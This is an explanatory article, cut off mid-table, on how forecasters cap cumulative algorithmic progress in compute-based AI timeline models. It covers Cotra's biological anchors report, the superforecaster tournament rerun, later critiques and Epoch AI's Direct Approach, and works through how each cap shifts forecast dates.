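# Caps on Cumulative Algorithmic Improvement in AI Timeline Models

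## How algorithmic progress enters a compute-based forecast

A compute-based forecast estimates when developers will be able to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a given ability, assuming that the main obstacle is computation, or "compute". Training repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers until it performs well on a body of data, which takes a vast number of additions and multiplications. Forecasters count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Because the totals run to dozens of digits, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000.

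Compute-based forecasts usually estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Better algorithms bring that date closer because they get more out of every FLOP. Several forecasters cap the total contribution algorithms can ever make, and in forecasts that look decades ahead, the choice of cap can shift the estimated date by years.

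### Requirement, supply and date

The calculation starts from a compute requirement, R, which is the FLOP needed to train the target system with the algorithms of a stated base year. Training the same system with later algorithms would take less compute. Forecasters could not measure R directly because nobody had trained such a system when they wrote, so they estimated it by comparison. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and set out six hypotheses about how much compute a comparable machine would need. A visual guide to the report from the research group Epoch AI gives medians of about 10²⁸ FLOP for the hypothesis that starts from one brain's computation between birth and age 32, and about 10⁴¹ FLOP for the one that counts all the computation of evolution since the first neurons.

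The forecaster compares the requirement with physical compute, P(t), which is the FLOP that developers perform in the largest training run of year t. It depends on how much money a developer will spend on a run and how many FLOP a dollar buys. Both have grown quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If that trend continued, training runs would be roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030.

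The forecast date is the first year in which P(t) reaches R. Because R is so uncertain, forecasters usually put a probability distribution over it. The probability of TAI by a given year is then the share of that distribution that physical compute has reached by that year. The forecast date is strictly the year in which somebody could afford the training run, and the run might not happen that year or succeed at the first attempt.

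### Two ways of counting the same gain

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods, architectures (the layout of a model's calculations) and data that reduce the FLOP needed for a given performance. Some researchers prefer the term "software progress", partly because better data may account for most of the gain, as a newsletter post from Epoch AI argues. The speed of progress can be measured by its halving time, the time it takes to cut a compute requirement in half. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. A halving time of 8 months means a gain of about 2.8× a year, or 0.45 OOMs.

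Let A(t) stand for the total algorithmic gain since the base year, so that A is 1 in the base year and 100 once the same performance takes a hundredth of the compute. A forecaster can apply A(t) to the requirement, which falls as algorithms improve. The date is then the first year in which

P(t) ≥ R / A(t).

Or the forecaster can leave the requirement where it was and multiply the supply. The product of physical compute and the algorithmic gain is effective compute, the amount of compute that would have given the same performance with base-year algorithms. The date is then the first year in which

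P(t) · A(t) ≥ R.

Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats the two descriptions as equivalent, and gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name two sides of the same change, counting cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less over time, and the "performance effect" is that the same spending buys more performance.

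An invented example shows the equivalence. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP with base-year algorithms, and the largest run in the base year (year 0) uses 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose also that physical compute grows by half an OOM a year and algorithms improve by a quarter of an OOM a year.

| Year | Physical compute P | Algorithmic gain A | Lowered requirement R/A | Effective compute P·A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
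| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 10²⁶ | 10 | 10²⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| 8 | 10²⁸ | 100 | 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ |

In year 8, physical compute meets the lowered requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP and effective compute meets the original requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP. Both happen in the same year because multiplying physical compute and the lowered requirement by A(t) gives effective compute and the original requirement. Without algorithmic progress, physical compute would not meet the original requirement until year 12.

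Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. Algorithmic progress therefore counts as much as equal growth in physical compute from better hardware and higher spending. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, reports John Crox's comparison based on Epoch AI data. Physical compute grew 3.6× a year and algorithms improved 3.0× a year, so effective compute grew 10.7× a year.

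Both ways of counting need R to be finite, meaning that some quantity of compute, however large, would have been enough to train the target system with base-year algorithms. Otherwise there is nothing for A(t) to divide. Davidson states this as an assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the method, objected to Cotra's report that a change of paradigm might not fit under "algorithmic progress" at all, much as no amount of money would have bought an aeroplane in 1900. The Astral Codex Ten post finds no change of that kind by 2026. This is evidence for the method over six years, but not over the eighty that some of the forecasts cover.

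### Why forecasters want a maximum, and four ways to treat it

Extrapolating an exponential trend in algorithmic progress does little harm over five years but leads to absurdities over eighty. Cotra's projection runs to 2100, and a halving time of 8 months would give 120 halvings in eighty years, or 36 OOMs. At that pace, the 10²⁸ FLOP requirement based on a single human lifetime would drop below one operation in the early 2080s. Halving times of two to three years, the range Cotra considered, give 8 to 12 OOMs by 2100 and reduce the requirement to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, her central estimate for the brain, a machine would have to learn what a person learns by adulthood with the computation a brain does in ten seconds to a little over a day. No theorem rules this out, but a forecaster who extrapolates the trend without a cap is committed to it, probably unintentionally.

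Other inputs have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a 2023 forecast, limits spending to a small share of the world's economic output, because naive extrapolation leads to training runs that cost many times that output. Cotra caps spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and assumes the price of compute levels off after a 6-OOM improvement.

The limit on algorithmic progress is the most that algorithms could achieve in reality, and nobody knows what it is. A cap is the maximum total algorithmic gain that a forecaster allows in a model, usually measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) from the base year. It is at best an estimate of the limit. Forecasters have handled this in four ways.

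**Without a cap**, the forecaster extends the trend, so A(t) equals the trend value G(t) in every year. This is defensible if the forecast date is close, and it avoids adding an unsupported number to the model. If the date turns out to be far away, it produces the absurd results described above.

With a hard stop, A(t) follows the trend G(t) until it reaches the cap and then stays there: A(t) = min(G(t), L), where L is the cap as a multiple (1,000 for a cap of 3 OOMs). This is unrealistic, because research does not proceed at full speed and then suddenly end, but readers can easily see in which year the cap takes hold.

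In the Direct Approach model, algorithmic progress levels off as it nears a cap, following the formula A(t) = L · (1 − exp(−G(t)/L)), where G(t) is the uncapped trend and L is the cap. A(t) stays within 5% of the trend while the trend is at least an order of magnitude below the cap. When the trend equals the cap, A(t) is at 63% of the cap, and it keeps approaching the cap without reaching it.

**Diminishing returns without a stated maximum.** Some forecasters let progress depend on research and make each gain harder than the one before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

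dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ, with β and λ above zero.

E is research effort, here the compute a company uses for experiments. The constant λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If both constants are 1 and effort never changes, A grows by the same absolute amount each year, so the tenth doubling takes 512 times as long as the first. Progress becomes very slow but never stops. If effort grows exponentially, A eventually does too, at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

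A related quantity, the returns to research, is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. It equals 1/β when λ is 1. This kind of model has no explicit cap. Progress slows only when research effort stops growing or grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty, so the forecaster's assumptions about future budgets limit progress much as a cap does in other models.

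A cap is binding if progress reaches it before the model's forecast date, because it then delays that date. In the example above, a hard stop at 1 OOM takes hold in year 4. After that only physical compute keeps growing, and it reaches the necessary 10²⁹ FLOP in year 10, two years later than without the cap. A hard stop at 3 OOMs would take hold only in year 12, after the forecast date of year 8, so it makes no difference. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, however, the uncapped date is year 16, and the 3-OOM cap delays it to year 18. The same cap can therefore leave the early part of a forecast unchanged and delay the late part.

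A curve that levels off gradually can delay the forecast date even when a hard stop at the same maximum would not. With a maximum of 2 orders of magnitude, for example, a hard stop does not change the forecast date, which falls in year 8, but the Direct Approach curve delays it by about four months.

### Where the two counts come apart

The equivalence holds when a single A(t) applies to everything. In practice forecasters break that condition in several ways, some of them by accident.

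The simplest error is a mismatch of base years. If R refers to 2020 algorithms but A(t) counts gains from 2023, the calculation omits three years of progress. In the example, that progress is worth 0.75 OOMs, and omitting it makes the forecast a year late. Caps can have the same mismatch. At a halving time of 8 months, a cap of 5 OOMs from 2023 equals a cap of about 6.4 OOMs from 2020, so two caps must be converted to a common year before they can be compared. For example, Epoch AI describes the maximum in its Direct Approach model as relative to 2023, but the formula beside it starts the count in 2022.

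A more serious difficulty is that efficiency gains at a fixed performance level differ from gains at the frontier, among the most capable models of the day. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell by a factor of 50. Only a 7.5× gain was common to all developers, and the rest came largely from techniques specific to individual companies. At the frontier, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold in their data. A forecaster who used 50 for A(t) would be applying to the largest training runs an efficiency gain measured in small models.

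Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which frontier is measured. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given point on it falls. The central estimate is about 6× per year among the most capable models, with an uncertainty range of 1× to 50×, and about 9× per year among models with the best algorithms for their size, with a range of 3× to 40×.

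Such differences may arise because some improvements save proportionally more compute at larger scale. The newsletter post from Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A single A(t) cannot describe a gain that varies with scale. Forecasters who count effective compute use the gain at the scale of today's training runs, while those who lower the requirement use the gain at the scale of the target, which may be many OOMs larger. The two gains are equal on the forecast date, when the actual run and the lowered requirement are the same size, so a forecaster who knew the gain at every scale would get the same date either way. In practice, forecasters have one multiplier, measured at whatever scales somebody has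 tested, and they apply it everywhere. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they assumed the gain was the same at all scales because they lacked the data to test this.

Finally, the cap itself may depend on which requirement is true. With the growth rates of the example, a forecaster might allow 1 OOM of improvement if the requirement is low and 3 OOMs if it is high. In year 12, physical compute would be 10³⁰ FLOP, and effective compute would be 10³¹ under the low requirement and 10³³ under the high one. Because no single figure for effective compute applies to the whole range of requirements, the forecaster has to lower each requirement separately, with its own cap, and then combine the dates. Cotra's forecast works this way. Her median requirements span 13 OOMs, and she sets a different maximum for algorithmic improvement under each hypothesis.

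## The biological anchors report: a separate cap for each hypothesis

Cotra set her six caps in a draft report. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework and that many of its numbers were not yet settled. Critics have since argued a great deal about how fast she let algorithms improve but have written much less about the caps, although the caps affect her dates more than the rates do from the 2040s onwards.

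### The six requirements and their caps

Cotra bases the lifetime and evolution hypotheses on a count of total computation. For the other four, she assumes that the model will do as much computation per "subjective second" as a brain does per second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. She then estimates how many subjective seconds of data the training takes.

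That number depends on the size of the model and on its effective horizon, which is roughly how much data developers need to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a model that only predicts the next word, the horizon is about one subjective second. The short-horizon hypothesis covers horizons from about one to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), the medium-horizon hypothesis from 1,000 to a million (about 12 days), and the long-horizon hypothesis from a million to a billion (about 32 years). The genome hypothesis also assumes a long horizon, but with a model that has only as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as the human genome has bytes.

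Cotra set a halving time and a cap for each hypothesis, both applied to the 2020 requirement. One OOM is about 3.3 halvings. The lifetime hypothesis therefore reaches its cap of 2 OOMs after about 23 years at a halving time of 3.5 years, and the evolution hypothesis reaches its cap of 5 OOMs after about 33 years at a halving time of 2 years. The last column extends each trend to 2100 as if there were no cap.

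| Hypothesis | Requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Cap | Year the cap runs out | Requirement in 2100 with cap | Requirement in 2100 without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2043 | 10²⁶ | 10²¹ |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2040 | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10²³ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2050 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10²² |
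| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2047 | 10³⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2053 | 10³⁶ | 10²⁹ |

Cotra's figures for the short-horizon hypothesis are slightly inconsistent. She describes room for about 2 OOMs of improvement, but a fall from 10³¹ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP is only about 1.5 OOMs. The cause may be rounding, since a 2020 requirement of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP would make the figures consistent. Epoch AI's visual guide also gives somewhat different medians for three hypotheses (10³² for the short horizon, 10³³ for the genome and 10³⁷ for the long horizon). These discrepancies suggest that the requirements are accurate to about one OOM at best.

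The last column shows that, without caps, the order of the hypotheses would also change. In 2020 a medium-horizon model requires about 3,000 times as much computation as a short-horizon one, but by 2100 it would require less, only because Cotra gave it a shorter halving time. The evolution requirement would fall by 12 OOMs instead of 5 and end up below the capped short-horizon requirement.

### Where the rates and the caps came from

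Cotra took her rates mainly from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They rebuilt six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the score that AlexNet, the 2012 model, had achieved on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. EfficientNet-B0, the 2019 model, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and a curve fitted to the six results gives a halving time of about 16 months for the computation required. Outside machine learning, they also report that commercial software for mixed integer programs (planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers) halved its solving time on fixed hardware about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

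Cotra's other source was Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Grace wrote largely before the deep-learning boom, mostly about other fields, and her results were hard to convert into halving times. Cotra relied only on the judgment of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who knew the study and thought it consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then lengthened these figures to between 2 and 3.5 years. In both sets of results, researchers could optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark. Nobody can do that for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one, so the gains have to come from work on substitutes such as image classifiers and language models. They may also have to cover several separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, before the total requirement falls by half. Cotra described the size of this adjustment as a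 matter of judgement, and expected some readers to adjust in the opposite direction. She said she had done "very little research" on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model.

Cotra set six caps instead of one because the hypotheses differ in how much computation better algorithms could save. If a transformative model needs little computation even with 2020 algorithms, as under the lifetime hypothesis, those algorithms must already be fairly efficient, and further savings should be small and hard to find. A requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP would leave far more to save. The same reasoning fits the halving times, which are longest for the hypothesis that requires the least computation.

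This supports the order of the caps but not their sizes, and there is some reason to think Cotra set them too low. The mixed-integer series amounts to 19 halvings in 21 years, or about 5.8 OOMs, which is more than her largest cap. The ImageNet series amounts to 1.6 OOMs in seven years, while she allowed only 2 OOMs for all the years after 2020 under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses. Neither series refutes her, because both come from narrow tasks and she expected less improvement on broad ones. But she had no comparable series that levelled off at 2 or 3 OOMs.

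At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Her lifetime requirement starts four OOMs higher. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that engineered systems tend to compare badly with natural ones. Another is that a much lower figure would have implied a substantial chance that systems the size of AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, were already transformative. The 2-OOM cap keeps the requirement from falling below 10²⁶ FLOP, so even under the hypothesis based on human learning, machine learning always needs at least 100 times as much computation as the brain performs in 32 years.

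A defender of the cap can reply that a newborn brain already contains the results of evolution, which the figure of 10²⁴ leaves out. The reply has some merit, but it is a reason to doubt the lifetime hypothesis itself, and Cotra allowed for that doubt elsewhere by giving weight to hypotheses that count evolution's contribution.

### What the caps do to the dates

Cotra's assumptions about prices and spending can be used to estimate roughly when each cap binds. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by 6 OOMs, her maximum. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and she assumed it would grow 3% a year.

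On these figures, physical compute grows by 0.27 OOMs a year until about 2042, when spending reaches its ceiling. It then grows by 0.13 OOMs a year until about 2070, when prices stop falling, and by little more than 0.01 a year after that. Once algorithmic progress reaches its cap, gaining one more OOM from physical compute takes just under four years in the 2030s, about seven and a half years in the 2050s and nearly eighty years after 2070.

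The table gives the year in which the largest training run first meets each median requirement, treating every cap as a hard stop. The weights come from Epoch AI's guide. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six hypotheses put the requirement much too low.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Year affordable with cap | Year affordable without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2028 | 2028 |
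| Short horizon | 15% | 2035 | 2035 |
| Genome | 10% | 2042 | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 2044 | 2042 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 2063 | 2054 |
| Evolution | 10% | after 2100 | 2065 |

Under the lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses, developers can afford the training run before algorithmic progress reaches its cap, so the cap has no effect. The cap delays the run by two years under the medium-horizon hypothesis and by nine under the long-horizon one. Under the evolution hypothesis, it prevents developers from affording the run by 2100. Physical compute would then be about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP and hardly growing, while the run would still require 10³⁶ FLOP after 5 OOMs of algorithmic progress.

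The caps' effect on the median of the whole forecast depends on how widely each hypothesis spreads its probability. If each requirement follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, these inputs give a median of 2049 and a 78% chance that the run is affordable by 2100. Cotra also got 78%, but her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Removing the caps moves the median to 2046 and raises the chance by 2100 to 90%, the total probability she gave to the six hypotheses.

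At Cotra's rates, the caps add about three years to her median. They matter more at the far end of her forecast. She gave a 22% chance that no developer could afford the training run by 2100, and the caps account for about 12 percentage points of that.

### Revisions to the forecast

Few of those who have revised or criticised the forecast have discussed a cap. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a forum post from February 2022, objects that Cotra put a probability distribution on the requirement but used single guesses for prices, spending and algorithmic progress, so her final distribution leaves out uncertainty about these inputs and is too narrow. The post also argues about rates rather than a cap, claiming that computing prices will fall more slowly than she assumed, halving every three to four years or worse, and that forecasters should perhaps be as cautious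 about algorithms.

The complaint about single guesses also applies to the caps, because each hypothesis has only one. In the calculation above, raising the long-horizon cap from 4 to 5 OOMs moves that date from 2063 to 2055, and lowering it to 3 moves the date to 2073. Cotra's argument for the order of the caps gives no reason to choose one of these three values over the others.

Cotra revised her own forecast in August 2022, moving her median from 2050 to 2040. She raised the probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and gave 60% by 2050. The largest change was that she lowered the bar for TAI. She had imagined a model able to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, but now thought that automating most AI research work would be enough, since the resulting systems could quickly develop the remaining abilities. That made short-horizon training look more plausible. She also added a hypothesis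 for a language model simply scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

On the supply side, she corrected her starting price for computation. Large companies paid less than the rental prices she had used, newer chips were better, and developers used more of their capacity, so a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. Making only this correction in the calculation above moves the median from 2049 to 2043.

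None of these changes alters a cap. Cotra said that her projections for algorithms, prices and spending were simple trendlines to which she had not given much thought, and that growing investment in research would probably speed up progress. But she gave no new halving time and left modelling that effect to Davidson's extension of her framework. Her revision did reduce the caps' influence indirectly, by moving probability towards the short-horizon end, where developers can afford the training run before algorithmic progress reaches the cap.

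### The tournament rerun

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people made predictions about global risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post written with the institute, Hadshar (2023) entered the superforecasters' median answers into a copy of Cotra's spreadsheet.

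Their answers on physical compute were far more conservative than Cotra's. They expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years, spending to double only every 8.4 years, and the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, where Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. They were more optimistic about algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years compared with her 2 to 3.5 years.

With these inputs the model gives a 20% chance that the run is affordable by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, with a median of about 2090. The superforecasters' most aggressive estimates raise the 2100 figure to 71%, and their most conservative estimates lower it to 31%. The superforecasters did not believe the model. When asked directly, they gave a median probability of 3.75% to transformative AI by 2070, under a definition that required world output to grow by more than 15% in a single year.

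Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' halving time isn't closely comparable to Cotra's. The tournament asked only how far training efficiency on ImageNet would improve by 2024 and 2030, which is a short period and a narrow task. Cotra had lengthened her own halving times for that reason. As a check, Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time in the same proportion, from 1.6 years to 2.7, and the results hardly changed.

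The caps explain why. The tournament had no question about the maximum algorithmic improvement, so Cotra's six caps stayed in the spreadsheet. Algorithms reach the largest cap after 27 years if the halving time is 1.6 years, and after 45 years, in about 2065, if it is 2.7 years. The median is near 2090, so the speed at which algorithms reach the cap no longer matters.

The caps delay the median much more in this version than in Cotra's. The same rough calculation with the superforecasters' inputs gives a median of 2086, close to the published figure. Without the caps it gives 2055, because algorithmic improvement would have supplied 6.6 OOMs by then. About thirty years of the delay therefore come from caps that the tournament's participants never considered.

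Hadshar attributes most of the difference from Cotra's results to prices and spending. This is correct as long as the caps stand, because they leave nothing to offset slow hardware and slow spending. In explaining their forecasts, some participants suggested that training a good image classifier might require a minimum amount of computation, while others thought the technology was young and would improve greatly. These opinions affected the forecasts for 2024 and 2030 but not the level at which Cotra's curves flatten.

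### Was the rate the mistake?

Most later criticism is about the report's assumed rate of algorithmic improvement. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adapted the model to reflect his objections and got earlier dates. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also repeated the complaint about single guesses, writing that she had modelled core variables "as static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". In December 2023 he added a note that even his aggressive scenario had been too slow, and that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

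The blogger nostalgebraist objected more generally that the whole model amounts to an assumption that Moore's Law, the long decline in the price of computing, will continue. He added almost in passing that the forecast for algorithms depended on one paper about image classifiers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says in his 2026 retrospective that he never entirely understood the objection about Moore's Law, since every forecast has such background assumptions. The caps make the objection easier to understand, because they make it nearly correct for the second half of the century. By 2053 algorithmic progress has reached its cap under all six hypotheses, and spending has been at its ceiling for a decade. From 2053 until about 2070, nearly all the growth in effective compute comes from the falling price of computing, with a small contribution from economic growth.

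Alexander thinks the secondary remark was the important one. He says Cotra and Davidson got spending and prices nearly right but expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, far below the 3.0× in Crox's comparison. He attributes the error to the choice of task. Measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, so it gave a slow rate. His explanation resembles Cotra's argument that a low compute requirement leaves less room for improvement, although she used that argument to rank her hypotheses and did not apply it to the evidence for her rates.

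He concludes that correcting only algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Whether he is right depends on the caps, which the retrospective never mentions. The table shows the median year from the calculation above, using Cotra's requirements, prices and spending in every case.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | With Cotra's caps | Without caps |
|---|---|---|
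| Cotra's rates (1.2× to 1.4× a year) | 2049 | 2046 |
| 3.0× a year | 2049 | 2034 |

At 3.0× a year, algorithmic progress reaches the 2-OOM caps in 2024 and the 5-OOM cap in 2030. After that, further progress in the forecast depends on physical compute, as before, and the median moves by only a few months. Correcting the rate does raise the chance that the run is affordable by 2030, from about 6% to 11%, but without the caps the chance would be 26%.

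The result does not depend on the more exotic hypotheses. Alexander notes that the model's estimates barely change with only the hypothesis of a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, which falls in Cotra's medium range. For the medium-horizon requirement, progress of 3.0× a year gives 2044 with the 3-OOM cap and 2032 without it. His diagnosis is right if the correction includes both the rate and the cap. Cotra's caps had little visible effect because progress at her slow rates of 1.2× to 1.4× a year takes two or three decades to reach them.

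*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander posted on 15 February 2026, continued the dispute over Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*. Part of that dispute is about how much freedom the method gives its users. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, recalled that when he changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought correct, the median came out at about 2030. A critic questioned the value of a framework that could yield 2030 as easily as 2050, and suspected that his intuition had come before the model's result. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, and that he regards such models as aids to judgement.

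The caps limit the possible forecasts more than the critic supposed. With Cotra's requirements, prices, spending and caps, even instantaneous algorithmic progress would leave the median in late 2048. Changing the halving times alone therefore can't move the median to 2030, which would take higher caps, lower requirements or much more physical compute.

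## Epoch AI's Direct Approach: a cap drawn from a staff poll

In May 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a forecasting model with the same structure as Cotra's. It estimates the compute requirement from how language models improve with scale, rather than from brains and evolution. It has one cap on algorithmic progress, compared with six in Cotra's model. The cap is a probability distribution rather than a fixed number, and Epoch AI based it on a poll of its own staff.

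The forecast comes from many simulations, each of which draws a value for every uncertain input and finds the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of simulations that have exceeded the requirement by then. Epoch AI's default inputs give 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch AI warns that these figures extrapolate past trends and do not express its overall view, and its *2023 Impact Report* calls the result a "naive estimate".

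### The requirement

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), the report on the method, starts from the premise that a machine is at least as competent as a human expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. The reverse does not hold, since a program can play Go superbly in a style no human would use. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the requirement.

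Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Some loss is unavoidable because human writing is partly unpredictable. The remaining loss equals the average evidence that one token gives an ideal judge about whether a machine wrote the text. If that evidence is 0.01 per token (in natural-logarithm units), the judge needs about 180 tokens to be 90% sure. A better model has a smaller loss, so the judge has to read more text to be equally sure.

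Human judges need more text than ideal judges to recognise AI writing, and Epoch AI's median guess is that they need 53 times as much. Epoch AI counts AI as transformative once a human judge would need a certain number of tokens to recognise its scientific writing. Its 80% interval for that number is 2,000 to 222,000. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

The last step converts tokens into FLOP with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in which loss falls as a power of model size and of the amount of training data. Their exponents imply that the removable part of the loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, so text that fools a judge for ten times as long takes about 6.5 OOMs more compute. At Epoch AI's median guesses, the requirement is about 10³⁵ FLOP. Because this is an upper bound, Epoch AI multiplies the number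 of OOMs between the requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP by five-sevenths, which lowers 10³⁵ to about 10³². It also moves probability away from values near 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, because that run had not produced transformative AI.

### Algorithmic progress, step by step

Each simulation draws three numbers to calculate the algorithmic gain. The medians and intervals in the table follow from the distributions in Epoch AI's technical appendix. A quantity is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, and the two figures in brackets are that curve's mean and standard deviation.

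| Input | Distribution | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, R | Normal (0.550, 0.156) | 0.55 OOMs a year | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| Domain transfer multiplier, T | Lognormal (−0.410, 0.488) | 0.66 | 0.36 to 1.24 |
| Cap, a | Lognormal (1.65, 0.656) | 5.2 OOMs | 2.2 to 12 |

Epoch AI attributes the base rate to research on image recognition. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended a dataset of 124 image classifiers and fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. They found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, or 0.4 OOMs a year, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown measured a slower rate, a doubling every 16 months, at AlexNet's level of accuracy, partly because that level is low. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed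 halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88%.

In an appendix to that paper, Erdil and Besiroglu explain that they assumed a constant rate of improvement because they had too few models, most of them recent, to estimate a separate rate for each year. They caution readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. Their work therefore can't show whether progress was already slowing, which is the only sign of a limit that such data could contain.

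The domain transfer multiplier, which also came from a staff poll, adjusts the rate for systems that do more than classify images. Epoch AI's companion essay, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, gives a reason to expect a multiplier below 1: some methods improve results only on ImageNet, so a single benchmark overstates general progress. About four in five simulations have a multiplier below 1. Multiplying the median rate by the median multiplier gives about 0.37 OOMs a year, or 2.3×. The adjustment now looks too pessimistic, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later found a halving time of 8 months for language models, which corresponds to 0.45 OOMs a year, slightly faster than in image recognition.

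Epoch AI argues that there should be a cap because past exponential growth is unlikely to continue indefinitely. Its only support for the size of the cap is the staff poll. The median cap is 5.2 OOMs, a factor of about 160,000, which is slightly above the largest of Cotra's six caps. The 80% interval runs from a factor of about 180 to about a trillion. About 7% of simulations have a cap below 2 OOMs, and 16% have one above 10 OOMs.

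The annual rate is r = T · R, and the algorithmic gain in year t is

A(t) = κ(10^((t−2022)r), 10^a), where κ(v, l) = l · (1 − exp(−v/l)).

The first argument of κ is the uncapped trend and the second is the cap, both as multiples.

### Almost a hard stop

The function κ slows progress gently in ordinary units, but the forecast depends on orders of magnitude (OOMs). When the trend crosses the cap, the gain is 63% of the cap, which is only 0.2 OOMs short of the cap. The table follows a simulation with the median rate and the median cap, where the trend crosses the cap early in 2036. These figures and the other calculations below use Epoch AI's published specification, but Epoch AI did not report them.

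| Year | Uncapped trend (OOMs) | Hard stop at 5.21 OOMs | Direct Approach curve |
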